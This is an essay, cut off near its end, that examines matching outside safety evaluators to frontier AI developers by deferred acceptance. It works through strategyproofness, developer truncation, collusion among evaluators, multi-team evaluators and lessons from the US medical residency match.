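# Matching independent evaluators to frontier AI models by deferred acceptance: what the guarantee to proposers is worth when developers control access

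## Outside evaluators, model access and deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance is an algorithm that pairs two groups, such as students and colleges, using each group's rankings of the other. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published it in 1962, in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*. Members of one group propose in order of preference. Members of the other group hold the best proposal they have had so far, without committing to it, and reject the rest. The process stops when nobody has a proposal left to make. Versions of the algorithm assign new doctors to American hospitals and teenagers to New York high schools. Much of its appeal comes from a theorem that no proposer can gain by submitting a false ranking.

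Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, also need to be matched with outside organisations that test them for dangerous abilities and check their developers' claims about safety. Suppose a neutral body made those matches by deferred acceptance, with the evaluators proposing. The theorem means that evaluators could rank companies in their true order of preference, without guessing which ranking would get them the best match. But the company being tested would still own the model and decide whether to offer a place, when, with what information and on what terms. The theorem covers none of those decisions. No known AI evaluation programme uses deferred acceptance, and apparently no one has published a proposal for one, so this application is hypothetical.

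### Who tests frontier models from outside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which surveys current practice and argues for a much stricter system, estimates that dedicated safety evaluators employ only a few hundred people full-time. Many of these organisations are specialised nonprofits. METR, one of the best known, had between 21 and 50 staff at the start of 2026, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour, had 15 to 20. SecureBio works on biological risks, and Transluce studies what happens inside a model as well as its answers.

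Government institutes are larger, at least in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, operates on much less. Several governments also run tests together, but taking part does not guarantee access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews three published joint exercises and records what each of the ten member institutes did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but the published record contains no sign that it ran a model itself.

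Commercial firms do this work too. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Spread evenly, that would be about $200 million a year per company, well above the UK institute's whole budget.

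### What an evaluator needs from a developer

Anyone can test a released model by sending it questions and reading the answers. Evaluators call this black-box access. It leaves out a lot, but most evaluators had no other access at the end of 2025.

The released model may be the wrong one to test. Developers save many versions, or checkpoints, during training, and outside evaluators have often seen only the last one, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before the public does, and some of the worst failures could happen then. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use, and evaluators can't learn about those by questioning the model. An evaluator may also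 want a variant without the usual refusals, to find out what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

Evaluators also have limited time. Brundage and colleagues report that test windows rarely exceed a few weeks and are often only days long, whereas aviation certification takes months. Testers can lose much of a short window to low rate limits (caps on how many queries they may send), software faults that appear only after hours of running, and model updates that invalidate earlier results.

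Internal records matter most for the questions a company's own safety team would ask: how it trained the model, what its monitors have caught, and what its staff worry about. As of January 2026, evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or even basic documentation of training and deployment. That began to change in the autumn with embedded assessments, in which outside staff work at the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced what the company called employee-like access for a METR team. OpenAI named four embedded assessors in November, although researchers told NPR that the assessors' scopes were narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

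An evaluator also has to be able to publish. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, evaluators and academics ask for full editorial control and for public release of findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redaction for reasons such as security and privacy. They also ask for the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees and for protection from retaliation, including funding that would survive an unflattering report. OpenAI had published its own principles the same month. One of them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), is that the company should have time to fix findings before publication. These positions may be compatible, depending largely on how much time the company gets and who decides when it is up.

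Even then, a company may not act on what an evaluator finds. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. The count misses fixes that companies made quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the true response rate is probably higher, by an unknown amount. Still, a better way of assigning evaluators would improve only one part of a process that has other weaknesses.

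### How pairings come about now

Developers usually choose their evaluators. Adan and colleagues note that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and the companies' own language is consistent with this. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* refers to inviting external experts. Anthropic has named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators and says it is in early discussions with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. Participation is mostly voluntary, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says of safety testing as a whole. A few laws and codes have started to change this in limited ways.

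The two parties then negotiate a new confidential contract each time, covering scope, access and publication rights. Outsiders rarely see these terms. Sometimes the developer also pays the evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic announced its payments to Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

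An evaluator in this position has reason to keep the developer happy, because evaluating the next model will require a new invitation. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the evaluators on the same point, arguing that the operating standard their forum has written cannot deal with the influence of future access on current work. Neither source documents a case in which an evaluator softened a report for this reason. Bak-Coleman uses an invented example about dolls, and Brundage and colleagues reason from incentives. Several of them work for evaluation organisations, so they know the pressure first-hand but also have a stake in how it is described. The incentive seems real to me from the contracts alone, but how often it changes a finding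 is unknown.

Evaluators have preferences too. They get more requests than they can handle at full depth, so they weigh how risky a system is likely to be and how much they would learn, for example whether they could try a new kind of access. Matching algorithms address this situation, in which developers and evaluators both have preferences and openings are scarce.

Under a central match, developers would no longer invite evaluators themselves. They would register their openings with a clearinghouse, perhaps a standards body or a regulator, which would assign evaluators using rankings submitted by both sides. Contracts would still set the terms of each opening unless the clearinghouse's rules fixed them in advance. The reason to consider a match here is to keep developers from choosing their own evaluators. Clearinghouses elsewhere mostly handle large numbers of participants, but a handful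 of developers and a few dozen evaluation teams can find each other by phone. Deferred acceptance only partly removes the developer's choice, since the developer still submits a ranking and can put lenient evaluators first.

### Rankings, places and stable matchings

An *evaluator* is an outside organisation, or one team from it, that assesses a model it did not build. A *developer* is the company that built the model and controls access to it. A *place* is one opening for one evaluator team to assess one model, and its *access terms* are what the team may see, use, ask and publish, and for how long. A *ranking* is a list of acceptable partners, from most to least preferred. A participant that leaves a partner off its list declares that it would rather remain unmatched than be matched with that partner.

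A matching is *stable* when no evaluator and developer prefer each other to their assigned partners, and nobody has a partner it finds unacceptable. Stability matters because a matching does not last if participants keep abandoning it. If E1 and developer X prefer each other to their assigned partners, they can ignore the clearinghouse and sign a contract with each other.

A rule is *strategyproof* for a group of participants when no member can do better by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report. If a rule is strategyproof for evaluators, an evaluator can safely report its true ranking without predicting how competitors will behave or knowing which developers like it.

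Take three evaluators, E1, E2 and E3, and three developers, X, Y and Z, each with one place on one model. (Real developers may want several evaluators at once, and Gale and Shapley already allowed for colleges that admit many students, but one place each keeps the arithmetic visible.) Everyone finds everyone acceptable, and the true rankings are these:

| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
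|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | X | Y | Z |
| E2 | Y | X | Z |
| E3 | X | Y | Z |
| X | E2 | E1 | E3 |
| Y | E1 | E2 | E3 |
| Z | E1 | E2 | E3 |

E1 ranks X first, but X ranks E2 above E1. Similarly, E2 ranks Y first, but Y ranks E1 above E2. Nobody ranks E3 or Z highly.

### Running the algorithm

Let the evaluators propose.

1. E1 and E3 propose to X, and E2 proposes to Y. X prefers E1 to E3, so it holds E1 and rejects E3. Y has only one proposal and holds E2.
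2. E3 moves down its list and proposes to Y. Y prefers E2, whom it already holds, and rejects E3.
3. E3 proposes to Z. Z has no other proposal and holds E3.

Nobody has a proposal left to make, so the held proposals become final: E1–X, E2–Y, E3–Z. Acceptance is "deferred" because proposals are only held until this point. X did not commit to E1 in the first round, and would have dropped E1 for E2 if E2 had proposed to it later.

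Now let the developers propose, with the same rankings.

1. X proposes to E2, while Y and Z propose to E1. E1 prefers Y to Z, so it holds Y and rejects Z. E2 holds X.
2. Z proposes to E2, who prefers X and rejects Z.
3. Z proposes to E3, who accepts for want of anything else.

The result is E2–X, E1–Y, E3–Z. E1 and E2 have swapped places, and nobody's preferences have changed.

Both matchings are stable. In the one produced by the evaluators' proposals, E1 and E2 have their first choices. E3 would rather have X or Y, but X prefers E1 to E3 and Y prefers E2 to E3, so neither would agree to switch. In the matching produced by the developers' proposals, X and Y have their first choices. Z would rather have E1 or E2, but E1 prefers Y to Z and E2 prefers X to Z. There are six ways to pair three evaluators with three places, and the other four are all unstable. For example, if E3 has the place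 at X, either E1 or E2 must be at Z. That evaluator would rather have X, and X prefers both E1 and E2 to E3.

The stable matchings differ in whom they favour. When evaluators propose, E1 and E2 get their first choices, while X and Y get their second. When developers propose, it is the other way round. E3 and Z are matched with each other in both cases. For strict rankings of any length, every member of the proposing side does at least as well as in any other stable matching, and every member of the receiving side does no better than in any other. An evaluation scheme that let developers propose would therefore still produce stable pairings, but developers would get the evaluators they like best among all the stable outcomes.

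Letting evaluators propose also makes the rule strategyproof for them, as E3's run illustrates. X and Y rejected E3 before it proposed to Z. Trying them first did not hurt its chances at Z, because Z would have dropped any evaluator it ranked below E3 to make room, whenever E3 proposed. If places had been filled permanently in the first round, E3 could have lost its place at Z by trying X first. Under deferred acceptance, an evaluator can therefore list its real preferences in their true order, however unlikely it is to get its favourites.

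### Four powers of a developer

No such assurance covers the receiving side, and much of what a developer can do happens before or after the algorithm runs. A developer can misstate its ranking, withhold places or fill them in advance, shape or learn what evaluators know and report, and change the terms after the match. These four powers need to be considered separately because a remedy for one may not address another.

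Misstating a ranking is the only one of these that takes place inside the match. When evaluators propose and everyone reports honestly, X gets E1, its second choice. If X instead declares E1 and E3 unacceptable and lists only E2, E1 has to propose to Y. Y drops E2 for E1, and E2 then proposes to X. X ends up with E2, its true first choice, and E1 loses its own first choice despite having told the truth. Economists call this truncation because it cuts the list short.

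A developer can also keep its place out of the match. Suppose Y withdraws before anyone submits a ranking. E2, who would have gone to Y, now competes for X and wins. E1 is matched with Z, its last choice, and E3 is left without a place. The same would happen to these three if Y had filled its place by private agreement with a fourth evaluator, a pre-arranged match. Much of the harm falls on E1, even though it would not have worked at Y anyway. As the theorem guarantees, E1 still could not have done better by lying about its ranking, given the places left on offer.

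The effect of information is harder to see in an example, because the algorithm takes rankings as given. Perhaps E1 ranks X first because X has described six weeks of access with internal logs. If that description is too favorable, E1 will honestly report a ranking it would not have held had it known more, and deferred acceptance will act on it. E1 may also misreport its ranking if Y can find out that E1 ranked it below X. If E1 hopes to test Y's next model, it may rank Y first to please it, even at the risk of a worse place this time. Strategyproofness assumes that a participant cares only about its assignment in the current match, and Bak-Coleman's worry about future access is a reason to doubt that assumption for evaluators.

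The last power is to change the terms after the match. Suppose E1 is matched with X, which then cuts the six weeks to five days, or replaces the internal logs with the interface that every customer has. On those terms E1 might well prefer Y, which was matched with E2 but ranked E1 first. E1 and Y would then prefer each other to their assigned partners. A stable matching is supposed to rule this out, but the match has already closed.

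## What deferred acceptance guarantees to proposers

Two papers proved independently that a proposer can't gain by submitting a false ranking. Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, imagined a student named Machiavelli who applies to universities in a false order while everyone else applies honestly, and proved that he never gets a better university this way. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved the seemingly stronger result that an honest ranking is a proposer's best choice whatever the others report. The two results are equivalent because the algorithm uses only the reported rankings, whether or not they are honest.

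The guarantee to evaluators assumes that rankings have no ties and that each evaluator wants one place. Let t be evaluator i's true ranking, r any other ranking it might submit, and R the reports of everyone else, including developers. Let A(r, R) be the place, or no place, that i gets from evaluator-proposing deferred acceptance when it submits r. Then for every t, r and R, evaluator i likes A(t, R) at least as much as A(r, R).

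R, which includes the developers' rankings, is the same on both sides of the comparison. Those rankings don't have to be honest. Even if X has put the most lenient evaluator first, E1 should still rank the developers in its true order. But X's ranking and the number of places must not change in response to E1's ranking, so a developer must not add or withdraw a place after seeing who wants it.

The theorem also assumes that each place has a fixed value to the evaluator. E1's true ranking compares places on particular access terms, and those terms must be the same whichever ranking E1 submits. Roth explicitly stated the equivalent limit for labour markets, where the wage corresponds to access terms. His model covers civil service jobs whose wage is part of the job description, and excludes markets where employer and employee settle the wage as part of the match.

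### The menu behind the theorem

Roth (2007) calls the original proofs difficult in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, a survey of the field. There is now an easier proof that uses an evaluator's menu, which is the set of places it could obtain by submitting different rankings, given everyone else's reports. The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1979 that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each participant its favourite place from its menu. If E1 always gets its favourite from a set that its own report can't alter, it can't gain by lying. Conversely, if E1 sometimes missed its favourite place on the menu, it could gain by submitting a ranking that obtains it.

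One could always find a menu by brute force, running the algorithm once for every place to see whether the evaluator could get it. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, found a direct method for deferred acceptance:

1. Remove evaluator i from the market and run deferred acceptance with the developers proposing.
2. Put a place on i's menu if its developer finds i acceptable and either prefers i to the evaluator now holding the place or has the place empty.
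3. Give i its favourite place on the menu.

In the three-by-three example, if E1 is removed, X, Y and Z all propose to E2, who keeps Y. X and Z then propose to E3, who keeps X, and Z has no evaluator left to propose to. X prefers E1 to E3, Y prefers E1 to E2, and Z is unmatched and finds E1 acceptable. So E1's menu is X, Y and Z, and E1 gets X, as it did when the evaluators proposed. E3's menu is only Z, because without E3, X is matched with E2 and Y with E1, and both prefer those evaluators to E3. Ranking honestly is optimal for E3 too, but only because no ranking could get it a place other than Z.

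The developers propose in step 1, although evaluators propose in the rule itself, because the menu could otherwise include developers that E3 can't get. Suppose X and Y both moved E3 up to second place, so that X ranked E2, E3, E1 and Y ranked E1, E3, E2. If E1 and E2 made the proposals in E3's absence, E1 would get X and E2 would get Y, and both developers would prefer E3. But E3 can't get either one. If it proposes to X, X drops E1, who goes to Y. Y then drops E2, who goes to X, and X drops E3. When the developers propose instead, X gets E2 and Y gets E1. Neither prefers E3 to its match, so the menu correctly leaves both out.

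The proof that the method works relies on the older fact that every stable matching leaves the same participants unmatched. If the developers proposed and i rejected every proposal, the developers that proposed to i would be exactly the ones in step 2, because a developer proposes to i only after every evaluator it ranks higher has rejected it. Let H be the place that i gets when the evaluators propose.

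H must be on the menu. If i had listed only H, the same matching would still be stable, so i would have a place in every stable matching, including the one reached when developers propose. That place can only be at H, so H's developer must have proposed to i. Until then i had turned down every proposal, as in the imagined run, so H's developer proposes to i in that run too.

Nothing on the menu can be better than H. If i had listed only the places it ranks above H, it would have ended up with nothing, since all those developers rejected it. It would then also end up with nothing when the developers propose. But an evaluator that receives a proposal it has listed always ends up with someone, so none of those developers can have proposed to it. Evaluator i therefore gets its favourite from the menu, and nobody used i's ranking to work the menu out. (If i gets no place when the evaluators propose,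 the second half of the argument shows that its menu contains nothing it listed.)

An evaluator's menu can include partners it has in no stable matching. E1 is matched with X in one of the two stable matchings and with Y in the other. Z is also on its menu, because E1 could get Z by listing only Z.

The method also works when developers have several places. A developer is then on i's menu if it has room or prefers i to at least one of the evaluators it holds. The method also extends to matches in which each proposal specifies terms as well as a partner, provided the developers' choice rules meet certain conditions. Some choice rules don't meet them, and in those cases the guarantee can fail.

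### Whether evaluators would trust it

The guarantee is worth less if evaluators don't believe it and rank strategically anyway. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested this with 542 people, each competing against three computerised players for four prizes. One group learned the algorithm step by step, and 76% of them then worked out an outcome correctly at the first attempt. But the group averaged 56% on a test of whether they understood that honest ranking was safe, compared with 54% for people who had learned almost nothing about the algorithm.

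People given a short explanation based on menus scored higher on the test, at 71%. They were told that the others' reports determine which prizes they could get, and that they would receive whichever of these they had ranked highest. People given a textbook definition of strategyproofness scored 62%. The explanations changed behaviour less than they changed understanding. The average rate of honest ranking ran from 48% in the group that learned almost nothing to 59% in the short-menu group. Most people who scored above roughly 75 to 80% on the test ranked honestly at least four times in five.

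I don't expect these rates to carry over to evaluation organisations, which have more at stake than people playing for about ten dollars and could take advice. Still, a clearinghouse that published only the algorithm would probably be explaining the wrong thing. It could also tell each evaluator afterwards what its menu had been.

Part of the difficulty comes from stability itself. Economists call honesty *obviously* best when, at any point where a participant might depart from it, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski showed in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) that stable matching can't meet this standard in general, even as an interactive procedure. To see that honesty is best, E1 therefore has to follow an argument about what would happen in other cases, or trust someone who has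 followed it.

### Why developers can't have the same guarantee

Roth proved in 1982 that no rule that always produces a stable matching can make honesty best for developers as well as evaluators. His later survey gives a short proof that needs only E1, E2, X and Y from the example. These four still have two stable matchings, one best for both evaluators and the other best for both developers, and a stable rule has to pick one.

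If a stable rule picks the evaluators' favourite matching, X can gain by truncating its list to exclude E1. The developers' favourite is then the only stable matching, so the rule must choose it. If the rule picks the developers' favourite instead, E1 can get X in the same way, by declaring Y unacceptable. The designer therefore has to decide which side to protect. For AI evaluation, I think it should be the evaluators, because the match is meant to reduce the developer's influence over who does the testing.

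There are two ways to avoid the impossibility. One is to restrict which rankings developers may submit. *Compatibility between Stability and Strategy-Proofness* (2023) describes a condition called top dominance, due to Alcalde and Barberà, under which proposer-side deferred acceptance is strategyproof for everyone. In the extreme case, a regulator would write each developer's ranking from published criteria, so the developer could not misreport it.

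The other option is to give up stability. Evaluators could take turns choosing places, and developers would have no reason to lie because their rankings would have no effect. For small markets, there are less drastic compromises. Sugano (2025), in *Minimizing Instability in Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism Using A Linear Programming Approach*, searched for rules that are strategyproof for both sides and as stable as possible. With three participants on each side, the best rule allowed to use chance produced about a third as much instability, on average, as having participants choose in random order. Without chance, the worst case under any such rule leaves at least two pairs who would prefer each other to their assigned matches.

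How much instability matters depends on enforcement. Roth noted that American colleges and high school athletes could tolerate an unstable procedure because signed letters of intent stopped athletes from negotiating with other colleges. A regulator that can enforce assignments could also tolerate some instability, but a voluntary clearinghouse probably couldn't, because developers could leave.

### Evaluators that help one another

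Dubins and Freedman also proved a version of the theorem for groups. If several proposers collude and submit false rankings, they can't all get strictly better places. Dubins and Freedman had hoped to prove that if one colluder gains, another must lose, but David Gale showed them a counterexample.

Gale's example needs only two changes to the three-by-three market. E3 now prefers Y, then Z, then X, and Y ranks E1 first, E3 second and E2 third. If everyone reports their true preferences, E3 proposes to Y and displaces E2. E2 then proposes to X and displaces E1, and E1 proposes to Y and displaces E3. E3 ends up at Z, and E1 and E2 get their second choices. If E3 instead lists Z first, E1 and E2 keep their first choices. E3 is matched to Z either way, but when it misreports, X and Y each get an evaluator they rank lower.

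So E3 can help E2 a great deal without being worse off itself. As Roth pointed out in his survey, if E2 can pay E3 even a penny, both gain, and the group theorem no longer applies. For evaluators, the payment could be a share of a grant, a subcontract or co-authorship of a report. Goodwill might be enough, since these organisations know one another and many would see nothing wrong with agreeing who should apply where. Whether this harms anyone outside the match depends on the developers' reasons for their rankings. If Y ranked E1 first for its expertise, the public may lose something too.

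### An evaluator with several teams

Collusion is even easier when E2 and E3 belong to the same organisation. A large one such as the UK AI Security Institute could presumably send teams to several developers at once. The individual guarantee then fails as well, even if every developer behaves perfectly.

The following example adapts one in Roth (1985) about colleges and students. Evaluator M has two teams, and evaluators N and P have one each. Four developers, D1 to D4, each offer one place on one model, and each model has the same number as its developer.

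| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (two teams) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| P | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D1 | P | M | N | – |
| D2 | N | M | P | – |
| D3 | M | P | N | – |
| D4 | M | N | P | – |

If everyone is honest, the proposals run like this:

1. M proposes to D1 and D2, N to D1, and P to D3. D1 prefers M to N and rejects N.
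2. N proposes to D2, which prefers N to M and rejects M.
3. M's free team proposes to D3, which prefers M to P and rejects P.
4. P proposes to D1, which prefers P to M and rejects M.
5. M proposes to D4, which has no other proposal.

M ends up with models 3 and 4, its two last choices, because its two teams were in effect competing with each other. When one team proposed to model 3, it displaced P, which then took model 1 from M's other team.

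Now suppose M lists only models 1 and 4. D1 prefers M to N, so N moves on to D2, and P stays at D3. M gets model 1, its first choice, instead of its third choice, and keeps model 4, so it is better off on any sensible view of what the pair is worth. In Roth's version of the lie, M lists only models 2 and 4 and gets both, N gets model 1 and P gets model 3. All three evaluators then do strictly better than under honest reporting. When every proposer wants a single place, no matching can make all of them better off than deferred acceptance does.

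A different stable algorithm wouldn't help. This market has only one stable matching when reports are honest and only one after M's lie, so any stable rule has to choose those matchings and reward the lie. Experts missed this for a while. Dubins and Freedman wrote that their theorems also applied to universities making several offers, and Roth's 1982 paper extended its results to such cases too. In the 1985 paper, Roth corrected both claims and called his own earlier remark "incautious".

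M needs to know a lot about the other participants' rankings to lie successfully. If P had ranked model 1 first, P would have got it instead of M, and M's short list would have left M with only model 4. An honest ranking would still have got M models 3 and 4. I expect this risk would keep most participants honest in a market of thousands, but AI evaluation is a small enough market that M could probably guess most of the rankings.

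Entering each team as a separate proposer is a remedy only if each team ranks places for itself alone. Suppose M's teams are Ma and Mb, and every developer ranks Ma just above Mb. The theorem now applies to each team, so neither can get itself a better place by lying. But Mb can still do for Ma what E3 did for E2. If both teams are honest, Ma gets model 3 and Mb gets model 4. If Mb lists only model 4, it still gets model 4, but Ma gets model 1. A clearinghouse could ask teams to submit their rankings separately, but it would have trouble enforcing this between colleagues who share a director and a budget.

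Entering its two teams separately also prevents M from expressing preferences about combinations, because each team's list ranks only single places. M might want both teams at the same company so that they can compare notes, or might be able to staff only one biology assessment at a time.

Separate entry also doesn't settle how many teams M should declare. Tayfun Sönmez proved in 1997 that under any stable rule, a participant can sometimes gain by understating its capacity. If M enters only one team here, it gets model 1 and nobody evaluates model 4. M would gain from this if it valued model 1 more than models 3 and 4 together.

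Limiting each organisation to one place per match would restore the theorem within that match, but it would leave teams idle in a field already short of evaluators. A second round to fill the leftover places would use those teams, but it would also give evaluators a reason to plan across rounds. I suspect that letting each team enter separately is the better compromise, with organisations disclosing which teams belong together so that the clearinghouse can at least look for suspiciously short lists.

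### Smaller menus and broken guarantees

With one team per evaluator, the theorem survives a good deal of bad behaviour by developers. In the original three-by-three example, X's truncation and Y's withdrawal change E1's menu as follows:

| What happens | E1's menu | E1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | X, Y, Z | X |
| X lists only E2 | Y, Z | Y |
| Y withdraws its place before the match | Z | Z |

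In every row E1 gets its favourite place on the menu, even in the last row, where that is its worst place. A developer that decides without regard to E1's ranking can shrink the menu, possibly to nothing, and E1 still does best by ranking honestly. An evaluation programme could truthfully advertise its match as strategyproof under these conditions.

The theorem no longer holds when E1's report affects what is on the menu. Suppose X can read the evaluators' rankings before submitting its own. If E1 is honest, X lists only E2, as in the second row of the table, and E1 still ends up at Y. But if E1 lists only X, it will never propose to Y, so Y will keep E2 whatever X does. The best evaluator X can now get is E1, so X accepts it, and E1 has obtained its first choice by lying. A clearinghouse can prevent this failure by keeping evaluators' rankings sealed until the developers have committed to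 theirs.

Whether E1 should rank honestly can depend on the access terms. If X will cut access after the match for whichever evaluator it gets, E1 should still rank honestly, according to the access it really expects, though its options are worth less than advertised. If X cuts access only for evaluators that didn't rank it first, E1 may do better to rank X first even when it prefers Y.

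## The medical residency match: receivers that misstate their rankings

Sealing the evaluators' rankings stops a developer from reacting to them, but the developer can still misstate its own. American hospitals can do the same in the central match through which they have hired new doctors since the early 1950s. Applicants have done the proposing in that match since 1998. Simulations on the match's data suggest that hardly any hospital could gain by misstating its ranking, but some of the reasons for this don't apply to AI evaluation.

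### The redesign of the 1990s

Before the match, hospitals competed for students by hiring earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s students typically signed contracts two years before starting work. The National Resident Matching Program ended this practice, and by the 1990s it filled about 20,000 jobs a year. The hospitals' training programmes did most of the proposing in its original algorithm. Many students came to believe that this favoured employers, and some discussed ranking programmes strategically to compensate. Student groups campaigned for a change, and in 1995 the match's board commissioned an algorithm in which applicants would propose, along with a study of how much difference it would make. The board voted for the switch in May 1997, and the new algorithm first ran in March 1998.

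The match couldn't use the textbook algorithm unaltered because some applicants needed linked positions. About 4% of applicants entered as couples who wanted two jobs near each other, and others needed a first-year post to go with a second-year one. With such links, a stable matching may not exist. The new algorithm therefore adds applicants one at a time and repairs any instability as it arises. It found a stable matching in every year tested.

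Roth and Peranson, in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999), ran the old and new algorithms on the rankings that applicants and programmes had submitted in five different years. To estimate how many participants could have gained by truncating their lists, they cut every list on one side just above the partner its owner had obtained and ran the match again. They then restored the lists of those who hadn't gained and reran the match, repeating these steps until everyone still truncating did better. The counts are upper limits, since some of these participants gained only from other participants' truncations.

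| Year | Applicants | Placed differently by the two algorithms | Applicants who might gain (old / new) | Programmes that might gain (old / new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 / 0 | 15 / 27 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 22 / 0 | 12 / 28 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 13 / 2 | 15 / 27 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 16 / 2 | 23 / 36 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 11 / 9 | 14 / 18 |

The choice of who proposes, which students had campaigned over, changed the placement of 91 of about 111,000 applicants. When applicants proposed, 65 of them did better and 26 did worse. No applicant could have done worse in a market without couples and linked jobs. Having applicants propose also roughly doubled the number of programmes that might gain by truncating their rankings in most years, but the number stayed small. At most 36 of 3,745 programmes could have gained in 1995, and a closer check reduced that to about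 22.

The board adopted the new algorithm unanimously anyway. One argument was that the few people affected might care a great deal. An applicant knows whether they would rather live in Seattle or Miami, whereas a programme may see little difference between its seventh and seventeenth candidates.

Participants may already have been truncating their rankings, in which case the submitted rankings would hide the gains from doing so. Roth and Peranson checked this with simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences. With more than 10,000 jobs and 15 interviews per applicant, fewer than 0.1% of applicants got a different job when the other side proposed, even when participants' preferences were unrelated. The rate in the real data was about the same, so large hidden gains are unlikely.

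### What truncation can do in a small market

In the three-by-three example, X gets its first choice, E2, by listing nobody else. Y gains as much as X, although Y told the truth.

X's lie removes X from E1's menu, and it also removes another developer, Y, from the menu of E2, the one evaluator X wants. Under honest reports, E2 could have had X, Y or Z. Once X rejects E1, E1 takes Y, and Y prefers E1 to E2, so E2 can get only X or Z.

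Developers can use truncation in the same way in any market where each has one place. David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor showed in 1985 that if evaluators are honest, developers can obtain the stable matching they like best. Each developer cuts its list just below the best partner it has in any stable matching. The evaluators then propose as usual, the algorithm returns that matching, and no developer can do better by changing its list again. Roth had shown a year earlier that if evaluators are honest and no developer can gain by changing its own list, the result is stable under everyone's true rankings. A developer therefore can't use truncation to get an evaluator that prefers another developer willing to take it.

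In the worst case, then, evaluators who propose would still do best to rank developers honestly, but they would lose the usual benefit of proposing and get places no better than if developers had proposed.

Two things discourage hospitals from trying this. A hospital would need to know a good deal about other participants' rankings, and if it cuts its list too short, it ends up with an empty job. Both deterrents look weaker for AI developers. Like an evaluator with several teams, a developer could probably guess many of the rankings in so small a market. It may also lose nothing by having an empty place, whereas a hospital would be short a doctor. If Y preferred E2 to E1, for example, X's short list would fail, because E2 would stay at Y and X would get nobody. A developer that regards evaluation as a burden might be happy with that result, unless the scheme required it to have an evaluator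 before release.

"E2 or nobody" may even be such a company's true ranking. The clearinghouse could not then call it a lie, and no test for strategic behaviour would detect it.

Requiring developers to rank every evaluator would not stop X from gaining in the example, because X can submit E2, E3, E1 instead. It then holds E3 and rejects E1, E1 displaces E2 at Y, and E2 proposes to X, which drops E3 and accepts E2. This plan is also less risky for X, since it would have kept E3 if the plan had failed. Requiring full lists does help in other cases. In simulated markets with eight participants on each side, random preferences and full lists, only about 4 to 5% of receivers could gain by reordering their lists.

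### Why large markets are safer

X gains by lying because its rejection of E1 starts a chain that leads back to X. E1 proposes to Y, Y rejects E2 in favor of E1, and E2 proposes to X. In a large market with vacancies, the chain usually ends elsewhere. The residency match left more than 3,000 jobs unfilled in each of the five years, so a rejected applicant, or someone displaced by that applicant, would probably take one of those jobs.

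Immorlica and Mahdian (2005) proved this in *Marriage, honesty, and stability* for markets with equal numbers on both sides and one place each. Every proposer draws a short list of k partners at random, with popular partners more likely to appear, and receivers may rank all the proposers in any order. If k stays fixed while the market grows, the share of participants with more than one possible stable partner approaches zero. A receiver with only one stable partner can't gain by lying when everyone else is honest.

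When all receivers are equally popular, Immorlica and Mahdian also show that the expected number of receivers with more than one stable partner is at most e^(k+1) + k², where k is the length of the lists. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the market, so it becomes a negligible share of receivers as the market grows. But with lists of three it is about 64 receivers, which is too high to be useful in a market with ten places. With lists of 15 it is nearly nine million, so even for American hospitals the reassurance comes from the simulations.

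*Incentives and Stability in Large Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Kojima and Pathak, 2009) extends the result to receivers with several places, as most hospitals have. It assumes that proposers' lists stay short, that no receiver has too many places, that the number of proposers doesn't grow much faster than the number of receivers, and that every receiver finds every proposer acceptable. Under these conditions, the expected share of receivers that can gain by misreporting their rankings or their number of places goes to zero as the market grows.

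AI evaluation fails most of these conditions:

- **Size.** The theorems describe what happens as the number of receivers grows without limit, and there are only a few frontier developers. In a student project, Ankile, Krange and Yagi (2019), in *Approximate Strategy-Proofness in Large, Two-Sided Matching Markets*, simulated markets in which participants had similar tastes. About 16% of receivers could gain with ten on each side, and about 0.01% with a hundred.
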